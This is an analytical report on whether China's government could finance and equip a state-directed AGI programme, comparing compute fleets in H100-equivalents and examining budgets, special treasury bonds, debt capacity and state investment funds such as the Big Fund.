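# Could China Pay For and Equip a State-Directed AGI Effort?

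## What would a state-directed AGI effort need?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a capable person. There is no agreed test for it, and writers on the contest between the United States and China often leave the term undefined. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses it for the finish line of that contest. Strategists suppose that the first country to reach it will dominate for a century, and Harithas leaves open whether the term is a misnomer.

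Nobody can say how much equipment AGI would take without defining it. But outsiders can estimate what the leading AI developers use today and ask whether the Chinese government could pay for and supply equipment on that scale. A state-directed AGI effort here means a programme in which the state sets AGI as the goal and allocates the money, chips and power for it, whoever runs the laboratories. Whether Beijing wants such a programme is a separate question.

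Most of the cost is for compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute comes from accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. Engineers connect thousands of these chips over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on one job. A company that buys servers and builds data centres records the cost as capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets. Developers can also rent compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns very little of the hardware it uses, so most of the capital expenditure behind its models appears in the accounts of Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

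### Counting chips of different strength

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of them misleads, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware, converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (quick, low-precision arithmetic that suits AI) by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips, as its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated speed, and how much of that speed a developer gets depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch gives the same warning about Huawei's chips.

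China trails the United States by much more in estimates of computing power than in counts of chips. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold gap. For the same date, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% and that of five American companies at over 70%, a gap of about fourteen to one. The two gaps differ partly because of how powerful the chips are, and probably also because of timing, since Harithas relied on forecast deliveries and Nvidia's official exports to China later paused. Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

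China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in 2025 and set a target of 9,800 for 2030, according to *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on the ministry's September 2026 plan. The equivalent number of H100 chips depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only about half as many in the more precise 16-bit format. So 1,590 EFLOPS equals roughly 800,000 H100s if the officials counted 8-bit operations, and roughly 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones.

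Comparisons in exaflops easily go wrong. Harithas, for example, compared a Chinese target of 300 exaflops with 8,840 for the American laboratories and found a thirtyfold gap. That ratio is unreliable because he credited each H100 with 4,000 trillion operations per second, twice the rate Epoch uses, and gave no number format for the Chinese target.

### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, use the same accelerators for three kinds of work. The best known is the training run, in which a whole cluster trains one model for weeks or months. Harithas wrote that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and cited expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

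Experiments take more compute than final training runs. Before training a large model, researchers test many smaller ones to find which designs and data work, and most of these trials are never made public. Epoch estimated that research and experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. A government that bought only enough chips for one big run would lack the compute for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile.

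The remaining work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. A government laboratory with no public product could avoid the inference that serves users, though its researchers would still need some to test their models. It would also forgo the revenue that a company uses to pay for its chips.

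### Three forms the effort could take

Beijing could found a new state laboratory with its own staff and cluster. A single management would then decide how every chip is used, which is the simplest arrangement for one large training run. But the laboratory would start without the engineers, code and lessons from failed experiments that existing developers have built up, and it could not get these by acquiring more chips.

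Alternatively, the state could build a national cluster and lend it to laboratories of its choice. Much of what this would require already exists. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) reported that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, completed a 100,000-accelerator cluster called Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou on 10 July 2026 and connected it to the National Supercomputing Internet. That network, built under the science ministry's guidance, already gave outside users access to more than 200,000 GPUs (a common type of accelerator) in April, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

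The operators currently share this capacity widely. Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026) reports that Sugon has promised access to research institutes, universities, companies and individuals, and the showcase projects range from crop breeding to meteorology. To use the capacity for an AGI effort, officials would have to take computing time from those users and give it to one or two model developers for months.

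The state could also leave the work to private companies and steer them toward AGI through orders, cheap credit, permits or rules on which chips to buy. In September 2026, the cloud provider JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads announced a cluster of 100,000 Chinese GPUs. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) describes the plan alongside official encouragement of larger clusters and domestic chips. JD Cloud wants the capacity for supply-chain software, robotics and customers in other industries. The plan fits state policy on hardware, but it is not a state-directed AGI effort because nobody in government has set general AI as its purpose.

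Beijing's spending plans also separate a national cluster that the state lends out from companies that it steers. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft under which state telecom companies would run most of a connected network of data centres. The plan's total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg's sources could not explain how the state-run and private data centres would work together. Counting them as one Chinese effort assumes an arrangement that the drafters have not yet worked out.

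### Three sizes to measure against

The smallest useful benchmark is a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. That is the largest number in MIIT's September plan, although the plan refers to clusters of 100,000 "and above". If every accelerator matched an H100, the cluster would roughly equal OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023, which Epoch puts at 103,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 470,000 H100-equivalents for the developer Anthropic on one campus in Indiana. The Chinese cluster may be weaker than its chip count suggests. *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, notes that 100,000 Chinese accelerators do not automatically equal 100,000 comparable Nvidia chips and that Sugon had not published full specifications.

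The next size up is a fleet like OpenAI's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch based this on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW), which it converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives an estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill. Because the two estimates are close, this is the firmest of the three sizes. Other leading developers had less, from about 1.58 million at Google DeepMind down to about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

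If OpenAI split its computing power evenly between research and inference, a state laboratory with no public users would need roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to match the computing power OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. Epoch's figures, a 5% share of a world total of about 20 million, imply that all Chinese companies together owned about a million at that date. Even a research-only laboratory would therefore have taken most of the chips that Chinese companies had openly bought, leaving little for their other work.

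The largest benchmark is the combined AI compute of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI found that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They held about 14 million H100-equivalents, of which Google had about 5 million. The companies use much of this capacity to rank advertisements, recommend videos or serve outside customers, so the total overstates what any American laboratory can put into AGI. It is the right comparison only for a government that wants to equip several laboratories and run the resulting models across the economy.

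| Reference size | Compute in H100-equivalents | Power for the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 if each matches an H100 | about 0.15 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million | 1.9 GW |
| Five US hyperscalers, end of 2025 | about 14 million | roughly 15 GW |

The power figure for the single cluster is based on Epoch's estimate of about 1,450 watts per installed H100. The hyperscaler figure assumes that their chips use electricity as efficiently as OpenAI's. Less efficient chips would need more power for the same compute.

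Analysts disagree about which measure of compute matters most. Harithas argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up. He judged that it could already assemble 100,000 chips and probably go on to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. This is a good argument against treating the hyperscalers' 14 million as the bar. It is less convincing as an argument that one big cluster is enough, because developers use so much of their compute for experiments. Harithas also expects the approach to fail in the long run, once a single model takes millions of chips.

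### Stock and flow

The three sizes are stocks, or chips already acquired, while budgets and factory output are flows, or amounts per year. Comparing them requires specifying a number of years. A programme that starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents and adds 300,000 a year would have 400,000 after one year and a million after three. If no chips wore out, it would match OpenAI's end-2025 fleet halfway through the sixth year. OpenAI added about 1.4 million in 2025 alone, so by then that target would be long out of date.

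Official plans mix flows and stocks. In MIIT's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), the ministry's plan for the communications industry to 2030, the investment target of 3.8 trillion yuan (about $570 billion) is a flow added up over five years, and it covers information infrastructure of every kind. The 9,800 EFLOPS target is a stock, the computing capacity that should exist at the end of the plan. Bloomberg also compared unlike figures when it set China's draft $295 billion, which covers five years and works out at $59 billion a year, beside the $725 billion that American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

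Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world stock by adding up the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the level of a year before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and only about 12 million if it takes two. Contracts for capacity are signed even earlier. OpenAI claimed in 2026 to have reached 10 GW of capacity, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* noted that it had contracted 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, which means that part depends on future chips.

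### The scarcest input

An AGI effort needs money, chips, power and the ability to pool them, and whichever runs out first limits its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has enough money for a million H100-equivalents and enough electricity for two million, but its suppliers can deliver only 400,000. The effort would get 400,000, and doubling the budget would not help unless the extra money secured more chips, for instance by paying smugglers more, renting data centres abroad, or building factories that would start producing years later.

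Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, ran into this limit in 2025. Its capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan (about $12 billion), only 3% more than the year before and below its own target. The company had the money to spend more, but its president, Martin Lau, told investors that for long periods it could not get the accelerators it wanted to buy, as China Securities Journal (2026) reported.

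Pooling is the least familiar of the four inputs. The accelerators in a large training run must exchange results continually, so slow links or a few failed parts can delay all the others. Li Bin, the chief designer of Sugon 8000, told China Securities Journal (2026) in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 accelerators, and that using that many would hardly improve a model without further work on the algorithms. He was presumably speaking of Chinese systems, since Harithas had already described xAI's training cluster in Memphis as about that size. Leading Chinese developers had completed full pre-training, the longest stage of a training run, on about 10,000 of Sugon 8000's accelerators. Global Times later reported that more than 20 applications ran on the full system, though the results Sugon presented were in scientific research.

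A developer that can pool only 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators to train a single model can still use the other 90,000, because experiments and inference split into smaller jobs that can run side by side. In the hypothetical case above, the government could use all 400,000 of its H100-equivalents for research, but the size of the largest model it could train would depend on how many of them its engineers could get to work together on one training run.

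## How much could the central government borrow and spend?

China's central government can supply money more directly than any other input to an AGI effort. It can borrow, collect more profit from state-owned companies or cut other spending. It is hard to tell from the official figures how much it could spare, because the state keeps four separate accounts and its headline deficit covers only one.

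### Four accounts

The main account is the general public budget. Taxes go into it, and it pays for defence, schools, research and most other public services. A second account, for government-managed funds, receives money from special bonds and from local governments' sales of rights to use state-owned land. The account for state capital operations receives part of the profits of state-owned companies. The social insurance funds use contributions and government subsidies to pay pensions and medical benefits. The plans for 2026 below come from the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) and cover China's central and local governments together.

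| Account | Income, 2026 (trillion yuan) | Spending, 2026 (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| General public budget | 22.07 | 30.01 |
| Government-managed funds | 5.81, before special bonds | 11.87 |
| State capital operations | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Social insurance funds | 13.09 | 11.81 |

Adding up the columns would count some money twice, because officials move funds between accounts. In 2026 they plan to transfer 530 billion yuan of state companies' profits into the general public budget, and 3.1 trillion yuan of the social insurance income comes from government subsidies.

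### Why the headline deficit is too low

The finance ministry's deficit target for 2026 is 5.89 trillion yuan (about $880 billion), or around 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). The gap between spending and revenue in the general public budget is larger, at 7.94 trillion yuan. The ministry covers 2.05 trillion yuan of that gap with unspent money from earlier years and transfers from other accounts, and counts only the rest as the deficit.

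Special bonds make a bigger difference. The plan for 2026 included 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds, which the central government sells for named national purposes, and 300 billion yuan of special treasury bonds to strengthen state-owned banks. Local governments could sell another 4.4 trillion yuan of bonds for their own projects. The ministry counts all of this borrowing as income of the government-managed funds, so the headline deficit excludes it. With these bonds included, governments planned to take on 11.89 trillion yuan of new debt, or 8.1% of GDP, according to Caixin Global's *China's 2026 Budget Signals a Historic Shift in Offloading Local Debt* (2026). The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), also got just over 8% by combining the four accounts.

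Even 8% leaves out borrowing by state investment funds and by companies that local governments own. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) includes both in its "augmented deficit", which its *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts at 14.3% of GDP in 2025 and 14.2% in 2026.

| Whose borrowing counts | New borrowing, 2026 | Debt, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central government only | 4.6% of GDP | 29% of GDP |
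| Central and local governments, official debt | 8.1% | 69% |
| IMF's augmented measure | 14.2% | 127% |

The 29% and 69% are the ministry's debt totals divided by the IMF's GDP estimate. The IMF expects augmented debt to reach 135% of GDP in 2026 and 154% in 2030. Its narrower measure, which leaves out some of the local companies' debt, is 107% of GDP in 2026, according to *China*, a note by the consultancy Continuum Economics.

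Central government borrowing, the first row of the table, matters most for an AGI effort because Beijing sets it directly. The central government planned to borrow 6.69 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) in 2026, more than half of all new official debt. Caixin Global describes this as a change from earlier practice, when local governments borrowed heavily off their books to build infrastructure. In 2026 the central government took on the whole increase in the official deficit.

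### What the central government spends itself

Local governments receive 10.4 trillion of the 15 trillion yuan in the central part of China's general public budget for 2026. The central government's own spending is 4.54 trillion yuan (about $680 billion), including 1.91 trillion for defence and 874 billion for interest on the debt.

The central government budget gives science and technology 426.4 billion yuan (about $64 billion), 10% more than in 2025. This has to cover every field of research the central government supports. The Ministry of Finance promises more for basic research, national laboratories and major technology programmes, but gives no figure for AI. An AI laboratory on the scale of the leading American ones would therefore need new money or a large part of what other sciences receive.

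The central figure understates what the Chinese state as a whole spends on research. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* points out that most spending in categories such as science and education is local, and that the national budget report does not break it down in detail. But to redirect local research money, a central official would first have to get it out of thousands of separate local budgets.

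The central government could use some other money more easily. The budget includes 755 billion yuan (about $113 billion) for central government investment, which officials spread over many kinds of public works. There is also a 50 billion yuan reserve for unforeseen needs. The Central Budget Stabilization Fund, which holds savings for lean years, had 290 billion yuan at the end of 2025, and the 2026 budget draws 100 billion of it. That would leave about 190 billion yuan ($28 billion), which could pay for a good start on a national cluster, but only once.

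The central government can also take more from the companies it owns. Partway through 2025, it raised the share of their profits it collects, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Its income from these companies rose that year by about 165 billion yuan ($25 billion), or 73%, to 390 billion yuan. Repeating this increase would be harder, since the ministry expected to collect slightly less in 2026 as some companies' profits fell. These companies include the state telecom operators that would run much of any national computing network, so higher payments to the treasury could leave them with less to invest in data centres.

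### How a special treasury bond becomes a project

The central government's obvious way to raise larger sums is to issue ultra-long special treasury bonds, which usually mature after ten years or more. It raised 1 trillion yuan this way in 2024 and 1.3 trillion yuan (about $194 billion) in each of 2025 and 2026.

In March, the premier proposes an amount in the government's annual work report. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, then votes on the budget that contains it. In 2026 it voted on 12 March, according to the note to Xinhua's *Report on China's central and local budgets* (2026).

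The finance ministry sells the bonds in instalments. It began the 2026 sales on 24 April with 20-year and 30-year fixed-rate bonds, according to Xinhua's *China launches 2026 ultra-long special treasury bond issuance* (2026). It sold the last 20 billion yuan on 16 October.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, handles much of the allocation. It works with other ministries to list projects and set the amount each list will receive, and it can do this before the bonds are sold. On 20 April 2026, four days before the first sale, it published a second list of major projects worth 216.8 billion yuan. Global Times' *China has allocated nearly $30b in ultra-long special treasury bonds* (2026) reported on 3 July that the NDRC had already assigned all the year's money for equipment upgrades, more than three months before the bond sales ended.

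Local governments then spend most of the proceeds. In 2025 the central government spent 231 billion of the 1.3 trillion yuan itself and passed the other 1.07 trillion to local governments, though it still owes the whole debt. To fund a single national AI cluster, officials would have to keep much more of the money under central management or give one province an unusually large share.

### How much of it reached AI

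Xinhua's *China raises 1.3 trillion yuan via ultra-long special treasury bonds issuance* (2026) divides the 2026 proceeds into four uses:

| Use | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Major national strategies and security capacity in key areas | 800 | 119 |
| Trade-in subsidies for consumer goods | 250 | 37 |
| Equipment upgrades | 200 | 30 |
| Fund combining fiscal and financial measures to raise domestic demand | 50 | 7 |

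The trade-in money helps households replace cars and appliances, and the fund backs measures such as cheaper loans and loan guarantees. Neither helps much with building a training cluster. The equipment money went to about 11,000 projects in 22 fields, and Global Times's examples include old trucks, lifts in residential buildings and equipment for care homes. Some of the 22 fields may involve computers, but the programme spreads small sums across many projects.

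The remaining 800 billion yuan, for national strategies and security, supported 1,417 projects, according to Yicai Global's *China Finishes Issuing USD194.4 Billion of Ultra-Long Special Treasury Bonds for 2026* (2026). The article lists scientific and technological innovation, drainage, water projects, ecological repair along the Yangtze and university improvements among the fields supported, but gives no separate amount for AI.

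The NDRC's April list included AI. Its 216.8 billion yuan (about $32 billion) covered 336 projects in fields that also included underground pipes, transport along the Yangtze, farmland and universities, so AI probably received far less than the total. The average project got about 645 million yuan ($96 million), less than 1% of Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025. Some projects may have received much more, and the bonds may pay only part of a project's cost.

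Nobody outside the government can say how much of the 800 billion yuan in bond money went to AI. If a tenth did, a share chosen only for illustration, AI projects would have received 80 billion yuan, roughly what Tencent alone invested in 2025.

Beijing could probably use these bonds to fund a large AI cluster, because their "national strategies and security" category is already broad enough to include AI. Officials would have to either borrow more than the current 1.3 trillion yuan or cut funding for pipes, dams or trade-in subsidies.

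### What industrial policy already costs

Beijing could also pay for AI by giving less to other industries. The IMF estimates that China's industrial policy, meaning support that favours some industries over others, cost the equivalent of about 4% of GDP in 2023. That was roughly 5.2 trillion yuan ($770 billion), about twelve times the central science and technology budget for 2026. European Union countries reported state aid of about 1.5% of GDP in 2022, though the IMF warns that the figures are hard to compare.

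IMF economists added up cash subsidies, tax breaks on company profits, cheap credit and cheap land. They had data mainly for listed companies and extended the results to all firms. Chinese officials told the IMF that unlisted companies get less help, in which case the estimate may be too high. But it also omits several kinds of support, including other tax breaks and the stakes that state investment funds take in companies.

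On paper, diverting an eighth of this support would free 0.5% of GDP a year, but much of the support is not cash. When a city sells a factory site below the market price, or a bank lends to a manufacturer at a low rate, the finance ministry has no money it could spend on accelerators instead. Beijing would have to withdraw the benefit and collect the resulting income through taxes, land sales or bank profits, and local governments would get some of it. Some of the support also goes to industries that an AGI effort needs. Semiconductor and hardware companies were among the largest recipients of cash subsidies relative to their output.

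The IMF wants China to cut industrial policy by about 2% of GDP over the medium term, because it thinks current policies steer money and workers into the wrong places and make the economy about 2% smaller. Chinese officials accept that some local subsidies should end, but they intend to keep supporting new priority industries. A state-directed AGI effort would fit those plans better than it would fit the IMF's advice.

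### Does Beijing have room to borrow more?

One reason to think the central government could borrow more is that its own debt, at 29% of GDP, is low for a large economy. It also has plenty of potential lenders at home. China saved about 42% of its GDP in 2025, and banks with too few good borrowers have been buying more bonds. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 3.0% in 2020 to 1.8% in 2025. The market also absorbs large amounts quickly. Business Today's *China First Quarter Fiscal Spending Surges To US$1 Trillion* (2026) reported that treasury bond sales exceeded 3.6 trillion yuan (about $540 billion) in the first three months of 2026, although some of those bonds presumably replaced old ones that had fallen due.

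Cheap borrowing also slows the rise in the debt ratio. The 874 billion yuan interest bill for 2026 is about 2.1% of the debt outstanding at the start of the year, while the IMF expects GDP in current prices to grow by 3.8%. The existing debt therefore shrinks relative to the economy, even with interest added. The ratio keeps rising because the government takes on so much new debt each year.

Chinese officials told the IMF that government debt was 68.7% of GDP in 2024, well below the G7 and G20 averages, and that the risks were manageable. They object to counting the ordinary business debts of companies owned by local governments as government debt. The IMF does count them, but it still rates the overall risk to China's public finances as moderate and agrees that the country has some room to borrow. It advised China to add stimulus worth 0.8% of GDP in 2026, beyond what it forecast under existing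 policy, and to spend it on pensions, health care and unfinished housing.

The first argument against heavy central borrowing is that revenue is weak. General public budget revenue fell 1.7% in 2025. Central revenue fell 6.5%, partly because one-off payments had raised the 2024 figure. Central revenue fell another 1.7% in the first two months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue up 0.7 pct in first 2 months* (2026). Falling prices are part of the reason. When prices drop, the government collects less tax on the same goods and services, while its debts stay the same. The IMF expected the broadest measure of prices to fall 0.7% in 2026, after a 1% fall in 2025.

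Pensions are a growing claim on that revenue. In 2026 the central government is giving local pension schemes 1.25 trillion yuan (about $190 billion), almost three times its science and technology budget. The social insurance funds show a surplus of 1.27 trillion yuan for the year, but without government subsidies they would have a deficit of about 1.8 trillion. China has begun to raise the retirement age, and the IMF expects this to save 1.8% of GDP a year by 2040, which is too late to help pay for a programme this decade.

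Beijing may also have to pay some of the provinces' debts. Local governments are already replacing 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt, most of it owed by companies they own, with official bonds. The IMF puts these companies' total debts at about four times the official figure for hidden debt. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, concludes in *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* that the accounts are under more strain than they appear, and doubts that large spending increases are feasible. The government has also been cautious, keeping the 2026 quotas for ultra-long treasury bonds and local special bonds at the previous year's level although markets had expected a moderate increase (MNI, *China Keeps Fiscal Expansion Similar To 2025*, 2026).

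Much of the disagreement is about whose debts the central government will end up paying. Its own debt of 29% of GDP is a fair guide to what it can borrow if it lets banks and other lenders take losses on the local companies, but 127% is a better guide if it rescues them all. The outcome will probably fall between the two, and it matters more for a programme that costs several per cent of GDP a year than for one that costs half a per cent.

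### An extra 0.5% of GDP

Suppose Beijing borrowed an extra 0.5% of GDP every year from 2026 to 2030, the period of the current five-year plan, and spent all of it on an AGI effort. The table uses the IMF's GDP forecasts. It assumes that the government pays 1.8% interest on each loan, starting the year after it borrows, that it also borrows to pay the interest, and that the spending does not change GDP.

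| Year | GDP (trillion yuan) | Extra borrowing for the effort (trillion yuan) | Extra debt with interest (trillion yuan) | Extra debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 145.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| 2027 | 152.7 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 161.1 | 0.81 | 2.34 | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 170.2 | 0.85 | 3.23 | 1.9% |
| 2030 | 179.4 | 0.90 | 4.18 | 2.3% |

The effort would receive 727 billion yuan (about $109 billion) in its first year, 1.7 times the central science and technology budget. Over five years it would receive about 4 trillion yuan ($600 billion), roughly twice the draft $295 billion data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported.

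The added debt would be small compared with what China already expects to owe. The IMF's augmented measure of debt would be about 156% of GDP in 2030 instead of 154%. Interest would cost around 75 billion yuan ($11 billion) a year by then, or about 130 billion if the rate returned to its 2020 level of 3%. Bond buyers could probably absorb the extra supply, since the first year's borrowing equals about a fifth of the treasury bonds sold in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

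If the effort bought Chinese chips and construction work, some of the money would return to the government as taxes, and the spending would support an economy that is short of demand. Buying foreign chips would do much less for Chinese employment and output.

Matching the $725 billion that American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026 would take 4.9 trillion yuan, or 3.3% of China's GDP. Borrowing that much would nearly double the central government's deficit in the general public budget. Doing so every year until 2030 would add about 15% of GDP to the debt, before interest. The IMF already thinks China must eventually cut its augmented deficit, excluding interest, by about 7% of GDP to stop the debt ratio from rising. The government could match American spending in an emergency, but it would have to give up much of its other planned spending or accept a much faster rise in debt.

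Even the smaller programme would need the legislature's consent. The central debt ceiling for 2026 is 48.55 trillion yuan, which leaves about 630 billion yuan of room after the year's planned borrowing. That is a little less than the first instalment in the example. The Ministry of Finance also rules out spending beyond the approved budget, so officials would need a budget change to use that room.

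The government has made such changes before. In October 2025 it announced extra bond quotas worth 0.4% of GDP, and in 2023 it sold additional treasury bonds, though it didn't spend most of that money until 2024.

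## What can state funds, banks and bond markets add?

Beijing can also pay for AI through state investment funds, state-owned banks and the bond market. Most of this money never enters the budget that the legislature votes on. A fund buys part of a company and profits only if it can later sell its stake for more. Banks and bond buyers lend money that the borrower must repay with interest. An AGI laboratory could go years without a profit, so a fund's investment suits it better than a loan.

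### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is the central government's main vehicle for buying stakes in chip companies. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists its three rounds: 138.7 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2014, 204 billion ($30 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($51 billion) in 2024.

The finance ministry is the largest of the third round's 19 shareholders, with 17.4%, or about 60 billion yuan ($9 billion). The investment arm of China Development Bank, a policy bank (a state bank that lends for the government's purposes), holds 10.5%, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). China Daily (2024) reported that six large state-owned commercial banks promised a combined 114 billion yuan. Fortune (2024) describes other shareholders as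 investment firms linked to local governments. The state therefore controls far more of the fund than the ministry's 17.4%.

These shareholders do not have to pay at once. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China has ten years to pay the 21.5 billion yuan it owes from its own capital, according to its *Announcement on External Investment*. If every shareholder paid evenly over ten years, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan ($5 billion) a year, less than half of what Tencent invested in 2025.

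The first two rounds went largely into factories, including those of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes a shift in the third round towards advanced packaging, chipmaking equipment and materials, and AI chips. Many of these deals are small. For example, the fund put 450 million yuan ($67 million) into a developer of tools for stacking high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. It also bought stakes in designers of AI accelerators and of the switching chips that connect them.

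The change is less complete than TrendForce's account suggests. In October 2026, a vehicle of the third round took 15% of a Hua Hong company in Wuxi with $4.17 billion of registered capital, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). Hua Hong plans a production line there for "specialty" chips, which usually means parts such as power controllers and sensors. These are useful to Chinese industry but aren't used to train AI models.

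### From the finance ministry to a chipmaker

The finance ministry's pledge to the third round is an obligation to pay later. The fund's managers can spend the money only after the ministry has paid it into a common pool. The ministry supplies about 17% of what the fund spends, and the six commercial banks together supply about 33%.

In December 2025 the fund agreed to buy 8.36% of SMIC South. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) notes that this subsidiary runs SMIC's 7-nanometre process, its route to advanced chips. The purchase was part of a $7.78 billion capital increase, and a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *國家隊強力背書！ 大陸國家大基金持股中芯國際升至9.25%*, gives the terms. Neither source gives the fund's own payment, but it can be estimated from those terms. Investors paid $7.78 billion for $3.58 billion of new registered capital, or about $2.17 per dollar. Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's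 registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025) puts the subsidiary's registered capital after the increase at about $10.08 billion, and 8.36% of that is $842 million. If every investor paid the same price, the third round owed about $1.8 billion (12 billion yuan), of which the finance ministry's share was roughly 2 billion yuan.

SMIC South can then spend the yuan on machines, buildings and engineers. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) forecasts that most of the new capital will go to technical development and more capacity for its most advanced chips, but warns that limits on equipment make this difficult. If SMIC South cannot get a machine, the money for it stays unspent until it can.

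The fund gets its money back only when it sells. Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) reported that, in a separate deal, SMIC is issuing new shares worth about 40.6 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) to the Big Fund's first round and four other holders in exchange for their 49% stake in another subsidiary, SMIC North. The share swap raises no cash for new factories, although the press called it the largest merger in the history of Chinese contract chipmaking.

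Most of the third round's 344 billion yuan was probably still unspent in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending* reported that the fund began work on 31 December 2024 with a first 93 billion yuan ($14 billion) to invest. The SMIC South and Hua Hong stakes, the memory-tool investment and a 300 million yuan stake in a display-chip business come to about 17 billion yuan, or 5% of the 344 billion. The fund has made other investments, so the true figure is higher.

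### The AI fund and the venture fund

In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($9 billion). It backs young companies across the industry, from suppliers of compute and data to makers of robots and self-driving vehicles. Wang notes that part of its money came from the Big Fund's third round, so adding the two totals counts some of that money twice.

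The NDRC and the finance ministry followed in December 2025 with a national venture-capital guidance fund. Such funds take stakes in companies alongside other investors, in the hope of drawing private money where officials want it. The central government supplies 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), and regional funds and outside investors should raise the total to 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion), according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*.

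This fund could not pay for a frontier laboratory under its present rules. It favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and invests at most 50 million yuan ($7.5 million) in each, according to Caixin Global's *China launches $14 billion state fund to back strategic tech industries* (2025). At that maximum, the central government's 100 billion yuan would buy 2,000 stakes.

Investment has been slow so far. Three regional funds have a combined registered capital of about 122 billion yuan, based on figures in GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025), although the NDRC told China Daily that each was worth more than 50 billion (*Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms*, 2025). Wang counts just over 25 deals since the launch. If each was a direct investment of the maximum size, they total about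 1% of the registered capital.

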